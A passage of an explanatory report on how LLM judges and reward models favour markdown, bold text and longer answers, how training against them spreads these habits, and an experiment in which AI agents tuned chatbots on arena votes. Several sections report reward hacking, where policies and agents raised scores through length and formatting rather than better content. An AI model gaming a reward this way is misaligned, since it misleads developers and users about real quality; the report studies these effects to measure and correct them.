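Across eight leading models, the benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's ratings, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests that don't rely on preferences. Chatbot Arena's ratings, which come from human votes, had higher correlations with those tests, at 0.65 and 0.68. The judge thus seems to agree less with the tests than the voters it was meant to imitate do. With only eight models, though, a correlation of 0.40 could easily arise when the true value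 is zero or 0.8, so the paper's claim that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is too strong for these figures.

Feuer and colleagues then had judges rate each answer on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, as well as overall. Across the models, style ratings correlated with the overall verdict at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The judges may have based their overall verdicts on style, or they may have rated style higher in answers they already preferred.

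A second experiment avoids that ambiguity. The researchers altered every answer from one high-scoring model, had GPT-4o mini judge the altered answers, and measured how much the model's score fell.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

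An important factual error in every answer drew a much smaller penalty than brevity did. GPT-4o mini also wrote the compressed versions, with instructions to keep every factual claim, but it may have dropped some useful explanation, so part of the 63 percent could be deserved. The sarcastic versions were probably unpleasant to read, and a human might also have marked them down heavily. The small penalty for factual errors is harder to justify than the penalties for brevity and sarcasm.

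The same study shows how an LLM judge's scores can mislead a developer. DPO training raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto from 18.0 to 40.8, but its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The training did bring some real improvement, raising the model's safety score by 5 points. Two other models also scored higher with the judge but lost one or two points on the knowledge tests.

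"Style" in these experiments covers tone and wording as well as markup. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) isolated the markup by giving five judges pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. The share of pairs in which a judge chose markdown, minus the share in which it chose plain prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. All five are now old models, and newer judges may differ.

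Two people also judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time, and the other four judges between 73 and 97 percent. This is the most direct evidence that judges favour markdown more than people do, but the sample is very small. The human figure is far below the 90 percent that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for structure, perhaps because making an answer "more structured" reorganises it as well as adding markup.

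The judges differed on length. Llama and both Gemini models favoured answers that had merely been expanded, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter version. When the shorter answer was truncated, each of the five chose the complete one at least 88 percent of the time.

Better instructions can improve a judge without any training. Soumik had judges score five criteria and reason step by step, and ran every comparison in both orders. Agreement with human labels rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These gains cover errors of every kind, so we can't tell from them how much of the preference for markdown disappeared.

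### Deleting the data or adding a second head

Anyone removing a preference from a reward model has to decide how much of it should remain. Zhang and colleagues aimed for a win rate of 50 percent on their identical pairs, so that bold text and lists would give a response no advantage. Bharadwaj and colleagues aimed to match the preferences of people, who may have good reasons to like structure.

The simplest way to reach 50 percent is to delete every training pair that contains bold text or a list, so that the reward model never trains on a pair in which the preferred response has either. Zhang and colleagues lost 57 percent of their data this way, and the reward model became less accurate.

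The alternative they tried comes from an earlier method for length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two heads that share one network. One produces a quality score $q$ and the other a length score $f$. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the human choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(q_1 + f_1) - (q_2 + f_2)]}}$$

This alone would not separate quality from length, because the heads could divide the work in any way. The method therefore adds a penalty that training tries to make as small as possible:

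$$|\rho(q, n)| - \rho(f, n)$$

Here $n$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The penalty is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the two heads from relying on the same directions in the network. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only $q$.

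In ODIN's tests, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting human choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. The quality head still favored longer answers, however. It was right in 82.4 percent of pairs where people had preferred the longer answer and 45.4 percent of pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. Since people preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of pairs, the quality head must have chosen it in about 73 percent, compared with about 78 percent for the ordinary reward model. This drop was probably small because the penalty compares answers to many different prompts, whereas a preference concerns two answers to the same prompt.

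Zhang and colleagues replaced length with counts of bold text and list items. Bold text is rare in their training data, so many batches contain none, and a correlation with a column of zeros is undefined. They therefore grouped the pairs with formatting together and skipped the penalty in batches without formatting. The table compares the results. The last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

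| Training | Bold wins | Lists win | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The two-headed model lost almost all of its preference for bold text and lists, and its accuracy fell only slightly. The grouping was essential, since without it a two-headed model that targeted only bold text scored at most 84.2 percent on chat.

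Zhang and colleagues write that they kept the head they call $r^D$, but they probably meant the other head, $r^A$. Their penalty trains $r^D$ to correlate with the amount of formatting and $r^A$ to be uncorrelated with it, and they describe $r^A$ as the score for quality. If they had kept $r^D$, the model would have chosen bold text nearly every time, but it chose it half the time. The results make sense only if they discarded $r^D$, just as ODIN discards the length head.

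If better answers really are better formatted on average, an accurate quality score should correlate with formatting. The method's penalty forces that correlation to zero, so the head scores formatted answers below their true quality. Style control is less prone to this problem because it still allows good models to be heavy formatters. The RewardBench results can't show the effect, because Zhang and colleagues removed the test pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list.

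### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct finished reward models by training them further on new examples. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as list structure, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They kept the original preferred answer as the winner, to teach the reward model that adding structure is not enough to make a worse answer win. For structure, they combined 750 such pairs with 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

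Average disagreement with human majorities across the five features fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and overall accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. Disagreement on length fell by 3 points.

For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. The change could be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 15. But Bharadwaj and colleagues also offer a sensible explanation, which is that the reward models already chose structured answers as often as people did, so reducing that preference made them agree with people less. The new pairs can only reduce it, because the added structure always appears in the losing answer. A developer who wants to match human preferences should therefore measure how much a reward model's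 preference for structure differs from people's before trying to correct it.

### Editing a finished reward model

Several methods from 2026 change a reward model's internal calculations without retraining it. Sun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find differences between answers, to break the reward model's internal activity into features. To find the features that respond to markdown, they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown and then strip out the markup. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

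Average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose by 7.3 points, from 46 to 54 percent. It fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs, where formatting had favored the right answer, and by 1 point on normal pairs. The gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 42 points to 30. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to a preference for length, which the edit did not target.

A cruder edit shows how hard it is to separate formatting from everything else in a model's internal activity. Sun and colleagues calculated the average difference in that activity between formatted and plain answers and subtracted it every time. One reward model then scored 81.5 percent on hard pairs but only 20.8 percent on easy ones, so it was now rating plain answers higher regardless of correctness. Across the six models, overall accuracy fell to between 48 and 60 percent, close to guessing.

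Liu and colleagues edit only the reward head. For each attribute, such as length or formatting, they find the direction $C$ in the network's internal numbers that varies with it, and then remove part of the head's weight along that direction:

$$w' = w - \lambda \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C} C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the head stops responding to $C$ altogether. The method sets $\lambda$ so that accuracy on ordinary preference data falls by no more than a fixed amount. For each new dataset, it then picks the attributes that most affect the scores, without using the human choices.

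The edit raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. Further training on rewritten pairs, similar to Bharadwaj and colleagues' approach, reached 54.5 percent. In the 1,000 battles where voters chose the shorter answer, agreement with voters rose from 32.8 to 50.8 percent with the edit and to 37.0 percent with the further training. In both tests the correct choice is the plainer or shorter answer, so a reward model that had simply started to penalize length would also improve. Testing on battles where voters chose the longer answer would show whether that had happened.

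All these methods depend on someone naming the feature to remove. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that reward models give somewhat higher scores to text that resembles the writing of particular language models, a preference that such counts would miss. On average, this preference accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in how reward models rank answers, but it accounts for 4 to 16 percent with some individual language models.

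## Does training against such a reward make a model format more?

A reward model's preference for bold text affects users mainly when a developer trains a chatbot (the policy) to score well on that reward model. Even a small bonus for formatting can change the trained chatbot a great deal.

### How a small bonus grows

Suppose a policy writes four equally good answers to a question. The two plain answers score 2.0, and the two with bold text score 2.1. Several current algorithms subtract the group's average score from each answer's score, then divide by the group's standard deviation. The average here is 2.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the bold answers get a value of +1 and the plain ones −1. Training then makes bold answers more likely and plain ones less likely. A bonus of 0.01 would produce the same values, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of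 the bonus.

The bonus matters much less when the answers differ in quality. If they would score 1, 2, 3 and 4 without it, adding 0.1 to any two of them changes no answer's value by more than about 0.05. But what a policy learns about content on one prompt often does not help with the next. Better advice about vinegar improves answers about kettles, but bold text gets the bonus on almost every prompt and requires no extra knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a policy can exploit a format more easily than it can improve its content.

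A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this growth. If $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty, the policy that best balances reward against drift is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A bonus $b$ therefore multiplies the odds of a formatted answer by $e^{b/\tau}$. The reward model in the earlier maths example added 0.41 to every answer with a list, because such answers won 60 percent of votes. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of a list rise about 60-fold. A policy that started with lists in 10 percent of its answers would end with them in about 87 percent, provided that answers with and without lists score the same otherwise. Halving the penalty weight would bring that above 99 percent. Training often stops before it reaches this optimum, but the calculation shows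 how a 60 percent preference among voters could become a habit that appears in nearly every answer.

### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues traced a formatting preference from the training data to the finished policy. They took 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback whose GPT-4 ratings differed by more than one point and removed examples containing the pattern under study, either bold text or a list. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in the pattern.

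| Biased pairs added | Reward model chooses bold | Reward model chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

In the rows from 0.14% to 1.40%, each figure comes from adding pairs for that pattern alone. A 0.7% share is at most about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, chance could explain the small rise in bold at 0.14%, but not the rise to 88%.

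These pairs have an unusually strong effect for their number because the two answers in each differ only in markup. The reward model can fit them only by scoring the markup, and almost nothing in the cleaned data contradicts that pattern. In ordinary preference data, a formatted answer often loses because its content is worse. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of consistent evidence can create a bias, but it doesn't show how strong a bias a reward model would learn from arena votes. Nearly all of the experiment's labels came from GPT-4, and the researchers constructed the rest.

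### Training on old answers or new ones

In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers before training begins. The reward model picks the best and worst answer to each prompt, and DPO trains on those fixed pairs. Zhang and colleagues did this with five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, starting from Meta's finished chat version of Llama-3-8B, which already used a lot of bold text and lists. They trained four policies against four reward models, and all four used more bold text and more lists than the starting model.

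One of those reward models was trained only on the cleaned data, but deleting formatted examples from that data did not stop the policy from formatting more. The reward model's slight remaining preference for bold may have caused the increase. It may also have inherited a preference for formatting from the chat model it was built on, which formats heavily, and its training data included few formatted answers that could correct this. Or the best of the five answers may have been better organised. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

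To compare training methods, the researchers switched to a version of Llama-3-8B that had been trained only on example answers and used almost no bold text. They trained it against the reward model whose training data included both kinds of biased pairs. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO split them into three batches, and after each batch the updated model wrote the answers for the next one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples new answers throughout training.

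| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Score on GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

After one batch of 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy used these patterns about as much as the offline policy did after all 60,000. Training on more answers from the old model therefore seems to have increased use of the patterns much less than training on new answers from the updated model did.

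The reward model can favour bold text only if at least one of the sampled answers contains it. If the five samples for each prompt are independent, a model that uses bold in 0.37 percent of its answers will produce at least one bold answer for fewer than 2 percent of prompts, and a model that uses it in 4.2 percent will do so for about 19 percent. The next batch then has about ten times as many prompts on which training can reinforce bold text. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the frozen comparison model after each batch, so the penalty measured drift only from the latest version. The bonus in the formula above could therefore multiply the odds again in every round.

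PPO produced far more bold text than offline DPO but barely more lists. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new sampling, because PPO's penalty weight started at 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

Maths and coding ability changed much less than formatting. Scores on GSM8K moved by less than 4 points in either direction, and scores on a harder maths test and a coding test moved by less than 1.5. The AlpacaEval win rate tripled under iterative DPO, but AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 strongly preferred bold text in the test where the answers were otherwise identical. Adjusting for length does not remove that preference, so formatting may account for some of the improvement.

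The same study contains evidence that formatting can increase greatly without injected pairs. It includes two policies that other groups trained from the same starting model, using reward models built on larger collections of preference data. One, trained with iterative DPO, used bold in 41.5 percent of its answers and lists in 48.7 percent. The other, trained with PPO, used bold in 7.9 percent and lists in 57.4 percent. Ordinary preference data can produce a policy that uses more bold text than the deliberately biased one, although the two groups' data and training differed too much for an exact comparison.

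In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found a similar build-up without adding biased pairs. They repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on its own answers and used GPT-4o to infer which qualities decided the preferences. The mix of qualities moved further from the original as training went on. They counted tone, background knowledge and informativeness as well as format, so their result supports the general mechanism more than any claim about markdown.

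### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the chat version of Llama-3-8B and the reward model whose training data included both kinds of biased pairs. As $n$ grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent.

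These increases are modest. If each answer independently had a 42.8 percent chance of containing bold text, selecting only for bold would produce an answer with bold text in 89 percent of sets of four. But the prompt probably determines much of the formatting, so answers to the same prompt often look alike, and the reward model also scores other qualities. Unlike best-of-n sampling, which can only choose among answers the model already writes, training can make a rare kind of formatting common.

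Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, using one reward model in place of human raters and a second trained to imitate the first. They measured how the first model's score changed as they optimized for the second's, and found that the relationship had a different mathematical form for each method. How quickly optimizing a flawed score does damage therefore depends on the method as well as the size of the flaw.

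### Reward gains from longer answers

Length is the best-studied stylistic shortcut that policies learn. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from training came from length. They trained Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets, grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Answers in the same group are about the same length, so any improvement within a group must come from something else.

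| Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human choices | 55.7% | 100 to 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange, upvotes | 59.6% | 203 to 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, machine-made pairs | 63.1% | 59 to 94 | 27% |

In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores favored length more strongly than people did. Among answers to the same prompt, the scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Almost all of the reward the policy gained in training came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on the Stack Exchange data, partly because the starting answers were already close to the maximum length.

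Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, which they set above the starting model's average. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained with real reward models. A panel of LLM judges preferred the length-trained policies to the starting model in 56, 59 and 64 percent of comparisons on the three datasets, and the policies trained with real reward models in 58, 58 and 63 percent.

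LLM judges often prefer longer answers, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to reach its target length by writing more descriptively.

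### What the training objective favours inside a model

Counting bold text and tokens shows how answers change but not what changes inside the model. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied these internal changes in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. They kept the models frozen and added a small trainable component at one layer that could strengthen or weaken features a sparse autoencoder had found there. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no frozen comparison model.

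A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. "Style" features concern matters such as markdown, lists and punctuation, while "alignment" features concern ideas such as honesty and safety. The add-on raised the share of active features that were stylistic from 19 to about 50 percent in the smaller model and from 12 to about 42 percent in the larger one. The share of alignment features fell by 44 percent in the smaller model and 54 percent in the larger one.

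Ferrao and colleagues then switched off parts of the add-on to see which ones helped it fit the preferences. Without its changes to style features, the add-on lost about 58 percent of its improvement on the training objective in the smaller model and 21 percent in the larger one. Without its changes to alignment features, it lost about 1 percent in the smaller model and 6 percent in the larger one.

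The larger model used the style features but could match the preferences almost as well without them. When the researchers trained a new add-on that could not use these features, its loss (a measure of error) was 2.62 instead of 2.46. The smaller model did much worse without them, with a loss of 3.90 instead of 2.58.

The steered models were also poor chatbots. The larger one's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and its score on school maths fell from 76 percent to zero. The experiment is better evidence about which changes the training objective favours than about how ordinary chatbots behave. Its "style" category is much broader than the markdown that arenas count, and includes features for code comments and dashes.

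### Correcting for length during DPO

Developers can try to remove such a preference at this stage, even if it is already present in the data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, did so with a method much like style control. They subtract a cost of $\alpha$ for every token from the reward. If $|y|$ is the length of answer $y$, the best policy becomes

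$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\tau}$$

Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha |y| + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

Two answers to the same prompt share the constant, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The chance that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ then depends on

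$$\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \alpha\,(|y_1| - |y_2|)$$

The first two terms are ordinary DPO. The last term works like the length column in the arena's regression, except that the developer chooses $\alpha$ instead of estimating it from votes. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an answer 50 tokens longer than its rival has a 62 percent predicted chance of winning before training has changed the policy. Training therefore changes the policy less when the longer answer is preferred, because length already accounts for part of the preference, and more when the shorter answer is preferred.

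Park and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using one dataset of conversations and one of summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, with an average of 80 tokens versus 76 in the conversations and 38 versus 35 in the summaries. But ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Length-regularized DPO kept answers much closer to the starting model's length.

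GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers. With the same drift penalty, the win rates of ordinary and length-regularized DPO did not differ significantly. But when Park and colleagues compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths, the length-regularized ones won up to 20 percent more often on conversations and 15 percent on summaries. Ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate on conversations within the first tenth of a pass through the data, by which point its answers had nearly doubled in length. The length-regularized policy kept improving, and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

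The study also offers an explanation for why DPO makes answers so much longer than the data would suggest. The score that DPO implies was only weakly related to length, if at all, on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variation on the policy's own answers. Those answers tended to be much longer than those in the dataset, so the human choices provided less evidence about where extra length stops helping.

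*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a later variant made outputs 10 to 40 percent shorter. Another approach is to train on the reward model's actual scores. DPO uses only which answer won, so a tiny difference in score can count as much as a large one. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) found that methods that train directly on the scores showed less length bias than DPO and SimPO with the same reward model.

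A count of bold phrases could replace length in Park and colleagues' formula, but they tested only length.

### Larger and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the injection experiment on a much larger model. Zhang and colleagues lacked the resources to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Related experiments suggest that size may help a little. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods over-optimized at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A 2026 review, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, notes that the 6.9-billion model over-optimized less than the 1-billion one. Neither result is specific to formatting.

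Research on larger models has mostly measured length. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to write creatively. With an ordinary reward model, its answers averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 of unnecessary explanation or self-praise. With a reward model that writes out its assessment, and a different training algorithm, the averages were 1,292 and 58. The shortcut therefore persists in a model of this size, but its extent depends heavily on how the developer produces the reward.

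Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found a smaller increase in length. Training against Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores general preference, raised average length, including hidden reasoning, by 11 percent for Qwen3-4B and 10 percent for GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model. An LLM judge's scores for creative writing rose from 17 to 48 for Qwen and from 48 to 81 for GLM, but scores on a test of instruction following fell from 29 to 27 and from 53 to 40.

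Controlling length during this kind of training is difficult. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that subtracting a length penalty from the reward lets the policy raise its score by writing very short answers, whatever their quality. They instead multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length, so a short answer gains little unless it is good. Weng and colleagues first identify the answers in each group that are better than average, then give a bonus only to the shorter ones among them. This method reduced length by about a third compared with training on quality alone, and kept at least 98 percent of the average quality gain.

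Longer output doesn't always mean that a policy is exploiting its reward model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that length rose quickly during training on preferences, but mostly in the hidden reasoning, which the reward model did not judge. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that the same kind of training reduced long, repetitive output in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Its developers set a maximum length and did not exclude longer answers from training, which encouraged shorter ones.

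*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that models had learned before preference training. It used Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Some habits grew stronger during DPO and the reinforcement learning after it, and others weakened, but they generally did not disappear.

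## What happens when models are trained on arena votes or tuned for an arena?

In October 2026, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, received people's votes on it, and had three more days to improve it. Huang and colleagues set up RSI Arena for this experiment, which allows a comparison of each agent's work before and after it saw the votes. Because the agents were language models working on their own, the researchers could also examine records of how they used the votes.

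### Ten agents and one base model

All ten agents started from the base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model that could continue a text but had not learned to end an answer. Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of processor time on a shared cluster, and $300 for its running costs. The agents chose the training data and wrote the code themselves. Visitors then compared the ten chatbots with each other and with NVIDIA's chat version of the same base model.

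In the second stage, each agent received records of the 213 to 276 battles its chatbot had been in. Each record contained the user's questions, both chatbots' answers and the vote, but not the opponent's name. Huang and colleagues did not tell the agents that longer answers tended to win. They asked each agent to improve its chatbot using this feedback and any other legitimate method, and told it that people would judge the result again.

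The improved chatbots competed in a second arena, with new votes and new questions, and were never compared directly with the old versions. Huang and colleagues therefore compared each chatbot with NVIDIA's version, which was in both arenas and did not change. In the table, a gap is a chatbot's rating minus the NVIDIA version's rating in the same arena. The raw gaps are calculated from the ratings that the researchers published without style control.

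| Agent that trained the chatbot | Median answer, in tokens | Raw gap | Style-controlled gap | How the agent used its battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 to 508 | −386 to −81 | −207 to −35 | Imitated preferred answers |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 to 375 | −269 to −214 | −156 to −96 | Imitated preferred answers |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 to 460 | −199 to −102 | −92 to −24 | Did not train on them |
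| Kimi K3 | 394 to 468 | −220 to −205 | −112 to −125 | Preference pairs |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 358 to 382 | −215 to −167 | −113 to −68 | Preference pairs |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 to 322 | −246 to −155 | −160 to −62 | Imitated preferred answers |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 to 322 | −190 to −191 | −69 to −83 | Preference pairs |
| Grok 4.7 | 454 to 401 | −139 to −132 | −56 to −46 | Preference pairs |
| GLM-5.3 | 523 to 414 | −118 to −133 | −70 to −61 | Imitated preferred answers |
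| GPT-6 Astra | 519 to 305 | −21 to −93 | +1 to +7 | Rewrote answers itself |

With style control, eight of the ten chatbots improved relative to NVIDIA's version, and the median gain was 28 points. The DeepSeek-trained chatbot gained the most, 172 points, and its median answer became more than eight times as long as before.

### Did longer answers win the extra votes?

An agent that searches a few hundred battles for a pattern will quickly find that longer answers tend to win. GLM-5.3, for example, had 178 battles with a winner. If the longer answer won 72 percent of them, as it did in the first arena as a whole, it won 128 times, compared with the 89 expected by chance, a difference of nearly six standard errors. A pattern involving accuracy is much harder to find, because the agent would first have to check the facts in every answer.

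One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. To encourage longer responses, it changed its chatbot's training answers and system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation). Another agent used a reward model to choose between prompts and between saved versions of its chatbot. By the agent's own measurement, this reward model agreed with the votes about as well as answer length alone did.

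The raw ratings fit the idea that longer answers win votes. All five chatbots whose answers became longer moved closer to NVIDIA's version, and the Astra-trained chatbot, which shortened its answers the most, dropped the most relative to it. Across the ten chatbots, the proportional change in median length and the change in the raw gap have a rank correlation of 0.88, or 0.83 without the DeepSeek-trained chatbot. With style control, the correlation falls to 0.60, slightly below the roughly 0.65 needed to make chance an unlikely explanation in a sample of ten.

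The Step-trained chatbot is the clearest exception. It gained 91 points in the raw ratings and 98 with style control, while its answers stayed the same length. Its agent built training data and practice exercises from the battles. Huang and colleagues found that agents also responded to faults such as incomplete answers, needless refusals, repetition and answers that stopped too early, and fixing these can win votes without adding length.

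The Astra-trained chatbot shows that an agent with access to votes does not always make its chatbot's answers longer. Astra had already listed "often verbose" among its first chatbot's weaknesses. In the second stage it wrote 76 corrected answers to questions from its battles and trained the chatbot on those instead of copying the winning answers. With style control, the chatbot stayed level with NVIDIA's version, but in raw votes its brevity took it from 21 points behind to 93 behind. In a short extra round after the second arena closed, NVIDIA's version won 39 of 65 battles against it and lost 18. These results support the claim that voters favour longer answers.

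Voters may have had good reason to prefer the DeepSeek-trained chatbot's new answers. A 61-token answer has about 45 words, too few for much of the advice and explanation that visitors asked for. The French arena's votes show the same pattern on a larger scale, with extra length helping short answers far more than long ones. Style control reduces this chatbot's gain from 305 points to 172, so by that measure a little over half of its improvement came from something other than length and markup. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how the first chatbot would have done with answers as long as its opponents', and it seldom wrote answers that long.

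Its agent also changed several things at once. It trained the chatbot on a broad collection of public data and the winning answers from the chatbot's battles, each repeated 60 times, and it used a new system prompt to tell the chatbot never to refuse a harmless request. Many of those winning answers must have come from opponents, since this was the lowest-rated chatbot in the first arena. Imitating them could make the chatbot's answers better in content as well as longer.

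### Why the votes may not explain the gains

The experiment has no control group, because no agent worked for the extra three days without receiving votes. MiniMax M3.1 Flash came closest, since it trained on its own answers to public prompts rather than on the battles. Its chatbot still gained 68 points with style control, the third-largest improvement. Extra time can apparently produce a gain of that size, although MiniMax could still have read the battles and learned from them.

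The agents that imitated preferred answers gained 85 points on average, and those that made preference pairs gained 7. The difference may not be due to imitation, because three of the four imitators had the lowest-rated chatbots in the first arena. A weak chatbot has more faults that any further work might fix. A very low first rating may also include some bad luck, which is unlikely to recur.

The comparison with NVIDIA's version is also uncertain. That version joined the first arena only on the third day, and its style-controlled rating of 1,094 had a 95 percent interval from 990 to 1,200. Any error in this rating shifts all ten first-stage gaps in the same direction. If the rating was just 11 points too high, only five chatbots narrowed the gap, because three of the eight gains were 10 points or less. The gains of the DeepSeek- and Step-trained chatbots are too large for a small error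 to explain.

Gains in votes did not come with matching gains on benchmarks. Huang and colleagues measured progress on 12 capability benchmarks, using a scale where 0 is the base model and 100 is NVIDIA's chat version. The median change was 2 points, and the correlation between changes in benchmarks and changes in style-controlled ratings was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten chatbots. The DeepSeek-trained chatbot gained only 4 points despite its new votes.

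Benchmarks can miss real changes in both directions, though. The MiniMax-trained chatbot lost 18 points, largely because it stopped ending its answers in the format that the scoring programs look for. On one science test, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required final line, compared with 80 before. The DeepSeek-trained chatbot improved from −27.2 to −17.3 on WildBench, where an LLM judge rates answers to real users' requests. Its answers may have become more helpful, or the judge may favour longer answers, as the voters did.

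### Fine-tuning on arena conversations

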